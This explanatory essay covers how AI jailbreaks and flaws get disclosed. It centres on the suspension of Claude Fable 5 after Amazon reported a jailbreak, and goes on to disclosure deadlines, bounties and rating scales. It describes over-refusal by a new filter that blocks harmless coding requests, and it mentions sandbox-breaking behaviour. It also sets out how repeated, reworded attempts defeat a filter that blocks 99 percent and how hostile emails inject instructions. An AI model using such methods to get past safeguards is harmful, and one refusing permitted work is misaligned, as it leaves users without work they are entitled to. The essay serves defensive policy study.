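White House adviser David Sacks wrote that officials had acted "reluctantly" after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "refused" to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, Business Recorder reports. A person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the shutdown would never have happened if Anthropic had paused access or moved to fix the problem instead of dismissing it as isolated. Sacks also thought Anthropic was inconsistent in presenting itself as careful about safety while calling a jailbreak unimportant, according to IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide*.

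Anthropic argued that the technique was narrow and had given nobody an ability they couldn't get elsewhere. It later tested other models on the same material, and several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same software flaws. Every model tested could write the same demonstration code, even Claude Haiku 4.5, a much smaller model. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of line with it. She thought Fable 5 had given the kind of help that defenders need from AI.

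Anthropic ran these tests itself and also showed Moussouris the report. But other people can run most of the same models, so a false claim would have been risky. If the results are right, an attacker gained very little from the output Amazon obtained.

They don't show that the filter worked as intended. Anthropic's later description of its safeguards lists writing exploits among the tasks that Fable 5 should refuse, yet the model had written an exploit in one case. Officials might also have feared that the same technique would produce something worse. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of the model's special abilities, and the government's letter gave too little detail for outsiders to judge. Nolan mentions a report by the news site Semafor, based on unnamed sources, that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak. Semafor couldn't establish what evidence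 the officials had, and Anthropic said the White House hadn't raised Chinese access with it.

Anthropic seems to have the better argument about how much harm this particular output did. The government had more reason to ask for a quick fix than to demand a perfect one. According to press accounts cited by Herrera and Nolan, officials wanted safeguards nobody could bypass. But the two reporters add that many AI security experts say every current model can be jailbroken in some way and no technical fix is known. "Fix it or withdraw it" is a workable demand when a software flaw has a patch, but with a jailbreak, somebody first has to decide how much of a fix is enough. Anthropic has since begun drafting a shared scale for rating jailbreaks with Amazon and other companies.

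The episode also shows that a private report can have public consequences. Amazon didn't publish its technique, yet customers around the world lost a product for 19 days. Telling only the developer might not have had this effect, since the government acted after Jassy's call. A finder who tells an official about a flaw can't control what the official does next. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the directive could make AI companies less open with the government. Employees who find flaws in a partner's product may now hesitate to report them too.

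### What the new filter cost

Anthropic trained a filter to block the technique in Amazon's report. The company says the filter succeeds in more than 99 percent of cases, and that what gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found both extraordinarily strong.

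Anthropic admitted that the new filter also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary programming, but didn't say how many more. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* notes that users had already complained before the suspension that Fable 5 refused too much. BridgeMind, a group that tests coding models, reported that Fable 5's debugging score had fallen from 86.2 to 25.9 and its score for reorganising code from 73.6 to 38.4. IBTimes UK's *'Do Not Small Talk Me, I'm Expensive, I'm Paranoid'* notes that nobody had verified these results. The scores are also hard to interpret because blocked requests went to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which could still answer them.

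Even a small rise in false alarms can affect many people, because harmless requests vastly outnumber attacks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gets a million harmless coding requests a day and 100 attempts to use a known jailbreak. A new filter blocks 99 of the attempts, but it also blocks one more harmless request in every 200. That is 5,000 extra false alarms a day, or about 50 for each attack it stops. This may be acceptable if an attack could shut down a hospital, but it is much harder to justify if the attacker could get the same answer from another model.

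Some of the increase in blocked cybersecurity requests from July may be temporary. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026) reported that Fable 5.2 blocked about 60 percent fewer of these requests than Fable 5.1 in Anthropic's early testing. Anthropic considers the newer safeguards equally robust. The comparison is with Fable 5.1, so it doesn't show how much of the increase from July remains.

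### One attempt or a thousand

A filter that blocks 99 percent of attempts sounds almost complete, and for someone who tries once, it is. But an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of getting through and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts gets through is

1 − 0.99^n.

The table compares this with a filter that blocks 99.9 percent.

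| Attempts | 99% blocked | 99.9% blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 63.2% |

With the 99 percent filter, an attacker has an even chance of getting through after 69 attempts. If the filter let through a tenth as many attacks, he would need about ten times as many attempts, which a program can easily make if nobody stops it.

Real attempts are rarely independent. If the filter always treats the same text in the same way, repeating a blocked request achieves nothing. An attacker who changes the wording after each failure may learn what the filter misses and so improve his chances. But a company that runs the model can watch for repeated failures. If it closes an account after 20 blocked attempts, the chance of success per account is about 18 percent, and the attacker has to keep opening new accounts. Anthropic keeps Fable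 5 customers' data for 30 days partly to investigate jailbreaks. Nobody can set such limits on an open-weight model running on the attacker's own computer.

Anthropic's figure also covers only the technique in Amazon's report, and a filter tuned to one attack may do worse against others. *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) reports that 11 jailbreaks already known to the testing firm 0DIN worked on Fable 5 at its launch, compared with 91 on Opus 4.8 and 130 on Opus 4.7.

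Whether publication does less harm than silence depends partly on how many attempts each attacker can make. In the illustrative model, publishing on the day of the fix does less harm if it multiplies the number of attackers by less than the attackers' success rate before the fix divided by their rate after it. Suppose a jailbreak worked every time and now works once in 100 attempts. If each attacker tries only once, publication could multiply their number by almost 100 and still do less harm than silence. But if each can make 300 independent attempts and needs only one success, about 95 percent will succeed despite the fix, and publication does less harm only if it increases the number of attackers by less than about 5 percent.

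## Deadlines, private reports and withheld details

Someone who finds a flaw in an AI system has options between silence and full publication. She can report the flaw privately and set a date for publication, announce the flaw but withhold the attack, or share the attack with a few people she trusts. These arrangements can do much less harm than either extreme, but they all depend on other people doing their part.

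### Why a developer may not act without a deadline

A software company pays for a fix itself, while most of the damage from an attack falls on its customers. The customers can't complain about a flaw they don't know about, so the company has little to lose by putting off the fix. With a deadline, customers will hear of the flaw on a set date whether or not the company has acted. Google's staff, writing in the Google Security Blog (2010), gave this pressure on vendors as one of the main arguments for full disclosure, but added that there was no consensus on which policy was safer for users.

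Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, found that publicity speeds up patches. At any given moment, a vendor was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch if the flaw was public. If secret flaws took 100 days to patch on average, and the chance of a patch was the same every day, making them public would cut the average to about 40 days.

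That evidence is about publication itself, whereas a deadline is only a threat to publish. Google's Project Zero reported around the start of 2020 that vendors fixed 97.7 percent of the flaws it sent them within its 90-day limit, according to Security Magazine. The threat seems to work, although there was no comparable group of vendors without a deadline, and companies may pay more attention to Google than to a stranger.

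Vendors also have to believe that the deadline will be enforced. Anthropic uses its Claude models to find flaws in other people's software, and it too had a 90-day limit. About three weeks after Anthropic put its findings on a public dashboard, the security company VulnCheck noticed that ten had passed the limit without being published and that another 168 would reach it within 30 days. In *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that some serious flaws were overdue and gave their maintainers another 30 days. The extension may well have protected users, but maintainers who have seen one deadline pass without publication have less reason to worry about the next.

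### The new deadlines of November 2026

Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, announced that Project Zero would publish the details of each flaw 90 days after reporting it, whether or not the vendor had fixed it. The limit falls to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028. Under the previous rule, set out in Project Zero's *90+30 policy*, a vendor that released a fix within 90 days got another 30 days before publication so that users could install it. The table shows how many days Project Zero waits after reporting a flaw before publishing the details.

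| Vendor releases a fix on | Old rule | From November 2026 | From February 2027 | From January 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 20 | 50 | 90 | 60 | 30 |
| Day 47 | 77 | 90 | 60 | 30 |
| Day 83 | 113 | 90 | 60 | 30 |
| Never | 90 | 90 | 60 | 30 |

For now, the change helps vendors that work quickly. If a fix comes out on day 20, users have 70 days to install it before publication, compared with 30 under the old rule. If it comes out on day 83, they have only seven days. By 2028, a vendor that still needs 83 days will leave its users exposed to a published, unfixed flaw for 53 days.

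Silvanovich gives reasons for the change besides the growing risk of rediscovery. Language models help attackers turn a patch into an attack so quickly that Project Zero now assumes it takes no time. The team thinks withholding the details for a month after a patch only gave users a false sense of secrecy. It also finds several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year, so it can't keep negotiating with vendors over each one.

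For flaws it reports from 1 January 2027, Anthropic's new limits are 30 days for those of high or critical severity and 45 days for the rest. Its policy is more flexible than Project Zero's. According to Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, a maintainer who is making progress can ask for another 14 days. If attackers are already using a flaw, the limit is seven days. Anthropic will also generally wait 30 days after a patch before publishing full technical details, a delay that Project Zero has just abandoned.

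The Linux flaw Copy Fail supports Anthropic on this last point. The fix had been public for four weeks, but the reported attacks began only after the flaw's finders published the details. Waiting to publish details can therefore still protect people when a fix attracts little attention, though it will protect fewer of them as attackers use language models to read every change to a program.

The two organisations also disagree about whether severity should affect the deadline. Silvanovich argues that it shouldn't, because a severe flaw is no easier for attackers to find than a mild one. But a severe flaw does more damage if they find it, so a maintainer with time for only one fix should fix the severe flaw first. Project Zero answers that it reports only substantial flaws anyway.

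### Whether maintainers can keep up

Before changing its rules, Project Zero consulted the vendors it reports to most often. They worried most that a sudden change would give attackers details of unfixed flaws while vendors were still learning to work faster. They also feared that a tight deadline would make them fix flaws reported by Project Zero ahead of more serious ones reported by others, and that vendors with no hope of meeting the deadline would stop trying. Partly because of these objections, Project Zero shortened the deadline in stages.

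The security researcher Marcus Hutchins objected that software maintainers will eventually "burn out and give up", according to ITPro. Silvanovich replied that volunteer projects had taken less than 30 days to fix every flaw Project Zero reported to them in 2026, except for one that took 31.

Her figures are encouraging, but they cover only careful reports from one team. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 open-source projects by 2 November 2026 and knew of patches for only 629 of the flaws, or about 12 percent. Many of those reports may have been recent, and maintainers may have fixed some flaws without telling Anthropic. Large companies are struggling too. In a ProPublica article republished by Techdirt, Dudley and Burke report that a Microsoft manager said at a May 2026 meeting that Claude Mythos Preview was finding flaws faster than the company could patch them. In April alone,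 the model had found 231 critical or important flaws in SharePoint, a program for sharing documents.

A longer deadline doesn't solve this problem if the reports keep coming. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a project receives 15 reports a week, can fix 10, and handles them in order. The wait for a fix grows by half a day every day, so the project starts to miss a 30-day deadline on reports that arrive after about two months, and a 90-day deadline on reports that arrive after about six. The extra time is enough only if the reports slow down or the project finds more people.

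Finders can reduce the load. Anthropic says it includes a suggested patch where possible and agrees on a pace with maintainers before sending a project many reports. Some maintainers have considered the more drastic remedy of making reports public as soon as they arrive. One of them discussed this in April 2026 on Openwall's security mailing list (2026). More people could then help with the fix, and secrecy might achieve little if others were finding the same flaws with the same AI service. Some colleagues preferred to keep the existing system.

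### OpenAI's open-ended approach

In *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025), OpenAI expected AI to find many more flaws. Because some would be complex, it thought vendors might need more time, so it set no fixed deadline. The September 2025 version of its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* doesn't commit to a strict timeline either. OpenAI usually waits for the vendor's consent but may publish without it, for example if the vendor doesn't respond or hasn't made a proper effort to fix the flaw. A careless vendor therefore faces some pressure to act but can't know when OpenAI will publish.

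With more time, defenders can privately prepare fixes and other protections, as they did for two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language behind much of the web. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) describes about two months of this work with PHP's maintainers and several security companies. Two months is roughly the time Project Zero will allow from February 2027, and twice Anthropic's new limit for serious flaws.

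The security firm Wiz had found both flaws independently, and some details became public before the planned release. In The Indian Express' *Who keeps the internet running*, Ondřej Surý, who maintains PHP packages for two versions of Linux, says that people immediately began using AI to search for the flaws. The maintainers had to release the fixes a day early. On 21 October several organisations, including Japan's Finance Ministry, took services offline as a precaution. Fixes were ready by then because of the private work, but the people who knew the original schedule had planned for a later date.

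### A deadline for a flaw that nobody can fully fix

All these deadlines concern flaws in ordinary software. Anthropic's rules don't generally cover reports that outsiders send to Anthropic, as Infosecurity Magazine points out, so they don't commit the company to fixing a jailbreak in Claude within 30 days.

A software vendor can usually finish a fix by the deadline, but a company whose AI assistant obeys instructions hidden in emails may by then have only a filter that stops most attacks. If the person who found the flaw publishes a working attack email, attackers can reword it to get past the filter. In the illustrative model, when the fix was poor, publishing on the day of the fix did more harm than silence if it increased the number of attackers by more than half.

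Part of Project Zero's new approach suits AI flaws quite well. The team will still track whether vendors have fixed a flaw, but this will no longer affect the publication date. Silvanovich explains that vendors now use measures besides patches, such as temporarily switching off part of a program, which makes "fixed" hard to define. It is even harder to define for a jailbreak that worked every time and now works once in 50 attempts. Setting the publication date in advance avoids arguments about whether a flaw is fixed, but publishing full details on that date could put many people at risk.

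Both organisations make exceptions for flaws that take unusually long to repair. Project Zero did so for the hardware flaws Spectre and Meltdown, and Anthropic will agree on a separate timeline if a flaw affects critical infrastructure or requires a change to a technical standard. If they treated every AI flaw as an exception, though, their deadlines would put no pressure on developers.

The finder can keep the deadline but withhold the working attack. The researcher who found the email attack could promise to describe the general weakness publicly on 1 June, along with advice for customers and the results of a new test. She would report how often her original email and a set of variants still worked, without publishing any of them. The company would have a reason to improve its filter before the test, and customers could decide whether to switch off the assistant's ability to send messages.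 If the results were poor, she could repeat the test three months later.

### Who accepts reports about AI flaws

None of this helps someone who finds a flaw but has nowhere to report it. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies that build AI products. They found no public channel for reporting flaws at 96 of the companies (36 percent). Only 48 (18 percent) mentioned AI flaws in their policies.

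Only 8 percent of the companies that build the models lacked a channel, which is much better than average. Among companies that sell data science and machine learning platforms, 68 percent had none. Piao and colleagues suggest that attackers may find these platforms harder to reach than a public chatbot, which would make the gap somewhat less serious.

A company with a reporting channel may still refuse a report. The table shows how often the policies explicitly included or excluded certain kinds of flaw.

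| Kind of flaw | Included | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Copying a model | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| False statements by a model | 1 | 6 |

The counts are small because most policies don't mention these flaws, but the pattern is clear enough. Companies accept reports of problems that resemble ordinary security failures or threaten their own property, and they are more reluctant to accept reports that the model merely produced something it shouldn't.

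Google said it excluded jailbreaks because they affect only the user's own session and may be infeasible to prevent completely. OpenAI also cited issues it couldn't fix directly, and Meta cited results that researchers couldn't reproduce consistently. These are fair reasons not to pay for every new wording of a jailbreak, but much weaker reasons not to read a report, since a jailbreak can help a criminal harm people who never use the model. Some companies, including Google, accept such reports through a separate channel.

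Researchers also need to know that a company won't sue them. Some policies offer a safe harbour, a promise of legal protection for people who test a product in good faith. Two thirds of the policies that mentioned AI contained some form of this promise, compared with only 18 percent of the others. Without it, a researcher who finds a flaw may well decide it is safer not to tell the company.

Companies were changing their policies quickly when Piao and colleagues collected them. At least 20 made AI-related changes in 2024, and more than 15 did so in the first eight months of 2025. OpenAI opened a separate bounty programme for safety problems in March 2026, according to EverythingThreads' *OpenAI's formal harm-reporting program, launched this week* (2026). So the share of companies that accept reports about AI may be higher now.

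### Reporting a flaw that several developers share

Software companies have shared catalogues of flaws since 1999, and AI companies could in principle use the same system. Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues argue in *Mind the Gap* that it fits AI badly. A catalogue entry normally describes a mistake in a particular program, whereas most kinds of attack on AI work against many models. Almost everyone already knows that models are vulnerable to altered inputs, so an entry repeating this helps nobody. Bieringer and colleagues think reports should record which weaknesses attackers actually exploit, and in what circumstances.

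The circumstances matter because companies use the same model in very different ways. A vision system that confuses red and green may cause an accident in a self-driving car, but in a supermarket it might only misidentify an apple. The cause of a failure is also hard to find. It may lie in the training data, a reused model or the company's own changes, so each team can assume that the flaw is somebody else's responsibility. An attacker can also produce a new harmful input for every request, which would soon overwhelm a process that involves engineers, lawyers and press officers each time.

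When no fix exists, Bieringer and colleagues propose that organisations collect harmful inputs and release them in batches, which they call disclosure datasets. Developers would share the work of preparing the data and could use each batch to strengthen their next models. Batches would also help train filters, which need many varied examples. But publishing a batch would give attackers a ready-made collection, and a dangerous flaw might go unreported for months until the next release. It would be safer to give developers each batch privately and publish it only once most of the inputs have stopped working.

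*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) covers the same problem from the side of the people who find flaws. Longpre and colleagues want a standard form for reporting AI flaws, so that companies can more easily reproduce the flaws and sort the reports. They want developers to accept a broad range of reports and promise legal protection to researchers who follow agreed rules. Since one flaw can affect many companies, they also call for better ways to pass a report on to all of them.

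This would help most with attacks that transfer between models. A person who discovers that a kind of request defeats several chatbots shouldn't have to find the right address and negotiate a different deadline for each company. In the earlier example of two rival assistants with the same flaw, privately telling both companies did far less harm than telling only one.

Developers could also tell each other about attacks. In *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities*, Anthropic supports a process for model developers to share significant risks and ways to reduce them. Similarly, its disclosure rules for ordinary software say that if a flaw affects many projects, Anthropic aims to give every maintainer the information and support they need before it publishes. Doing this for AI would require competitors to trust each other with attacks on their products, and it would be hard to reach everyone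 who runs a copy of an open-weight model.

### Announcing a flaw and withholding the attack

Since July 2025, Project Zero has announced the existence of each flaw within about a week of reporting it to the vendor. The announcement gives the vendor, the product, the date of the report and the deadline (Willis, 2025). According to The Record, Project Zero withholds technical details, attack code and anything else that would materially help people find the flaw. The announcements are meant to warn companies that use the vendor's code in their own products, so that they can prepare for a fix.

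An announcement like this reveals very little about a program that may contain millions of lines of code. But as the PHP case showed, a few more details can now be enough for someone using AI to find the flaw. Withholding details is even harder with jailbreaks, because the general idea may be most of the attack.

In the Italian study *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (2025), for example, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues published the idea of using poems as jailbreaks, their success rates and a harmless sample poem, but withheld the poems that had produced dangerous answers. The Guardian reported that they had told the companies before publishing and had heard back only from Anthropic, which was reviewing the study.

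Attackers can write their own poems, so withholding the originals protected people mainly from those who would only copy and paste. It also did little to hinder defenders, because any developer could test its model with new verse, and developers the researchers hadn't contacted still learned what to look for. Later models are harder to compare with the published results without the original poems, but the researchers could run them privately for developers who asked.

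In July 2026 the jailbreaker known as Pliny claimed to have a universal technique but held it back. A claim like this gives almost nothing to attackers or defenders. Defenders can't test for a technique they know nothing about, and they already had good reason to expect that one existed. If the claim was true, a private report to the affected developers would have helped them far more than the announcement did.

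The security firm Mindgard had the opposite problem. Moonshot, the developer of the Kimi models, answered Mindgard's report only after the BBC asked about the findings. The BBC's questions worked much like a deadline, because the company then knew that the public might soon hear about the problem. But most finders can't count on a broadcaster's interest, especially if the flaw is technical or the company is obscure. A fixed publication date puts pressure on the developer whether or not the flaw would interest journalists.

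### Checking a claim when the evidence is secret

Outsiders have reason to doubt what they are told about an attack whose details are secret. The finder may be exaggerating to attract clients or followers, and a developer that calls the claim overblown may be protecting its reputation.

A finder can at least prove that she had her attack by a certain date if she announces it with a hash of her report, a short string of characters computed from the file. Anyone who later receives the report can recompute the hash and check that it matches, but nobody can reconstruct the report from the hash. In a Hacker News discussion of Project Zero's 2025 policy, the user tptacek described announcing flaws this way as a long-standing habit among security researchers.

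If a jailbreak is only a sentence long, someone could work it out from the published hash by guessing thousands of wordings and hashing each until one matched. The finder can prevent this by adding a long string of random characters to the file before hashing it. The hash proves that the text existed, but not that the jailbreak ever worked.

The finder can show that the attack works by letting an independent tester choose the tasks. Suppose she claims that her technique gets past a chatbot's safeguards on nearly any forbidden request. The tester picks 20 requests at random from a long list, and she has to produce an answer to each. If the technique worked on only 80 percent of the list, she would have about a 1 percent chance of succeeding on all 20. The tester can publish the result and the model's version without seeing the technique. He should control the account or the computer to make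 sure that the answers come from the chatbot and not from another model or the finder herself. He may then be able to see what she typed, in which case she has to trust him to keep it secret.

Bieringer and colleagues discuss the related problem of a company that wants to share an incident but can't reveal its model or data. They suggest identifying the cause and demonstrating it on an independent public model. Others could repeat the demonstration, though it wouldn't prove that the original system had failed for the same reason. They also mention zero-knowledge proofs, which show mathematically that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Such a proof could in principle show that a particular model gave a forbidden answer to a hidden input. They consider this approach promising but still at an early stage.

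For now, the most practical course is to have a trusted tester confirm the attack and to publish its hash at the same time. If the finder later releases the attack, anyone can check that it is the one she announced. Until then, the public has to rely on the tester's word, which is much better than relying on the finder's or the developer's.

### Sharing working attacks with a few people

Some defenders need the attack itself for the testing and training described earlier. Restricted sharing gives it to them without publishing it, but every additional recipient could leak it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each recipient independently has a 2 percent chance of leaking an attack before the fix is ready. The chance of at least one leak is then about 10 percent with five recipients and about 45 percent with 30. A finder should therefore start with the people who can repair or block the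 flaw, and add others only if they have something to contribute.

Limits on sharing can also be too strict. The organisations with early access to Mythos Preview found flaws that affected many others, and Anthropic later loosened its rules on what they could share. Quartz (2026) reports that American banks with access were passing findings on to smaller banks without it. They still had to allow time for patches and avoid releasing dangerous details. This is a sensible compromise, since a small bank may run the same software as a large one but is much less likely to get access.

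Vetting people is another way to control access. Security professionals can apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which adjusts Claude's safeguards to allow legitimate defensive work. Those approved can use the model to study or reproduce an attack without receiving somebody else's code. But vetting works better for established companies than for unknown students, and many jailbreaks come from people with no formal position. It also can't guarantee that approved people will behave well or keep their accounts secure.

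A testing service can avoid giving out the attack. Anthropic's OSS Scanner periodically uses the company's strongest models to check important open-source projects for flaws, and sends the findings to the maintainers for free. It checks ordinary software, but a similar service could run a private collection of jailbreaks against a developer's model and report how many succeeded. The developer could probably recover the jailbreaks from its own records, so the service would have to hold some back for a final test and replace the collection regularly.

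Bounty programmes pay finders to report privately. Piao and colleagues found such programmes at 40 percent of the companies they studied, but only 33 companies had public information about rewards for AI flaws. Of these, 20 paid for AI flaws on the same scale as for other flaws, nine generally paid more, and four paid less. Another ten companies in the study ran private programmes for invited researchers, who may see products or rules that outsiders can't.

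In November 2026 OpenAI raised its top reward for reporting security flaws to $172,000, including bonuses (Help Net Security, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, 2026). High-quality reports earn more, and OpenAI says a reliable working attack helps its engineers isolate the flaw, see when attackers can exploit it and develop a fix. The company can get this benefit without anyone publishing the code.

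A bounty can work even if a criminal would pay more, because many finders would never sell to one, though it has to cover the flaws they find. If a company excludes jailbreaks from its programme, someone who finds one can sell it, use it or publish it for attention, but can't earn anything by reporting it to that company. A company could also pay for a report, ask the finder to stay quiet and leave the flaw in place, so a finder should agree on a publication date as well as a price.

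### A shared scale for rating jailbreaks

Many of these arrangements require someone to decide how serious a flaw is. Anthropic's deadlines for ordinary software depend on severity, and so do most bounties. Companies can rate flaws in ordinary software with a common scoring system that has been in place for years. Piao and colleagues found only four companies, including Microsoft and Google, that had published their own way of rating AI flaws.

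Anthropic and the US government had no common scale in their dispute over Amazon's jailbreak of Claude Fable 5. With one, they could have argued about specific points, such as how many kinds of task the jailbreak covered and whether other models gave the same help, though that wouldn't have settled whether the model was safe enough to sell. After the dispute, Anthropic began drafting a scale with Amazon and other companies.

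A useful scale would have to rate how many topics a jailbreak works on separately from how much harm it enables. A jailbreak that works on every topic but produces only insults is less dangerous than one that works on a single topic and helps someone attack a power station, yet a combined score could rate them about the same. The rating should also include how many attempts the jailbreak needs and whether the attacker could have got the same answer elsewhere, and it should be updated when a filter or a new model changes either of these.

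Who gives the rating also matters. When Anthropic and a software maintainer disagree about severity, Anthropic generally accepts the maintainer's view. That is reasonable for ordinary software, because the maintainer usually knows the program best. But a developer that rates jailbreaks of its own model has a reason to rate them low, particularly if a high rating could lead a government to suspend its product. Its competitors may prefer a high rating. An outside laboratory would have less at stake, but it would need to see the attack and test it on the model that customers use.
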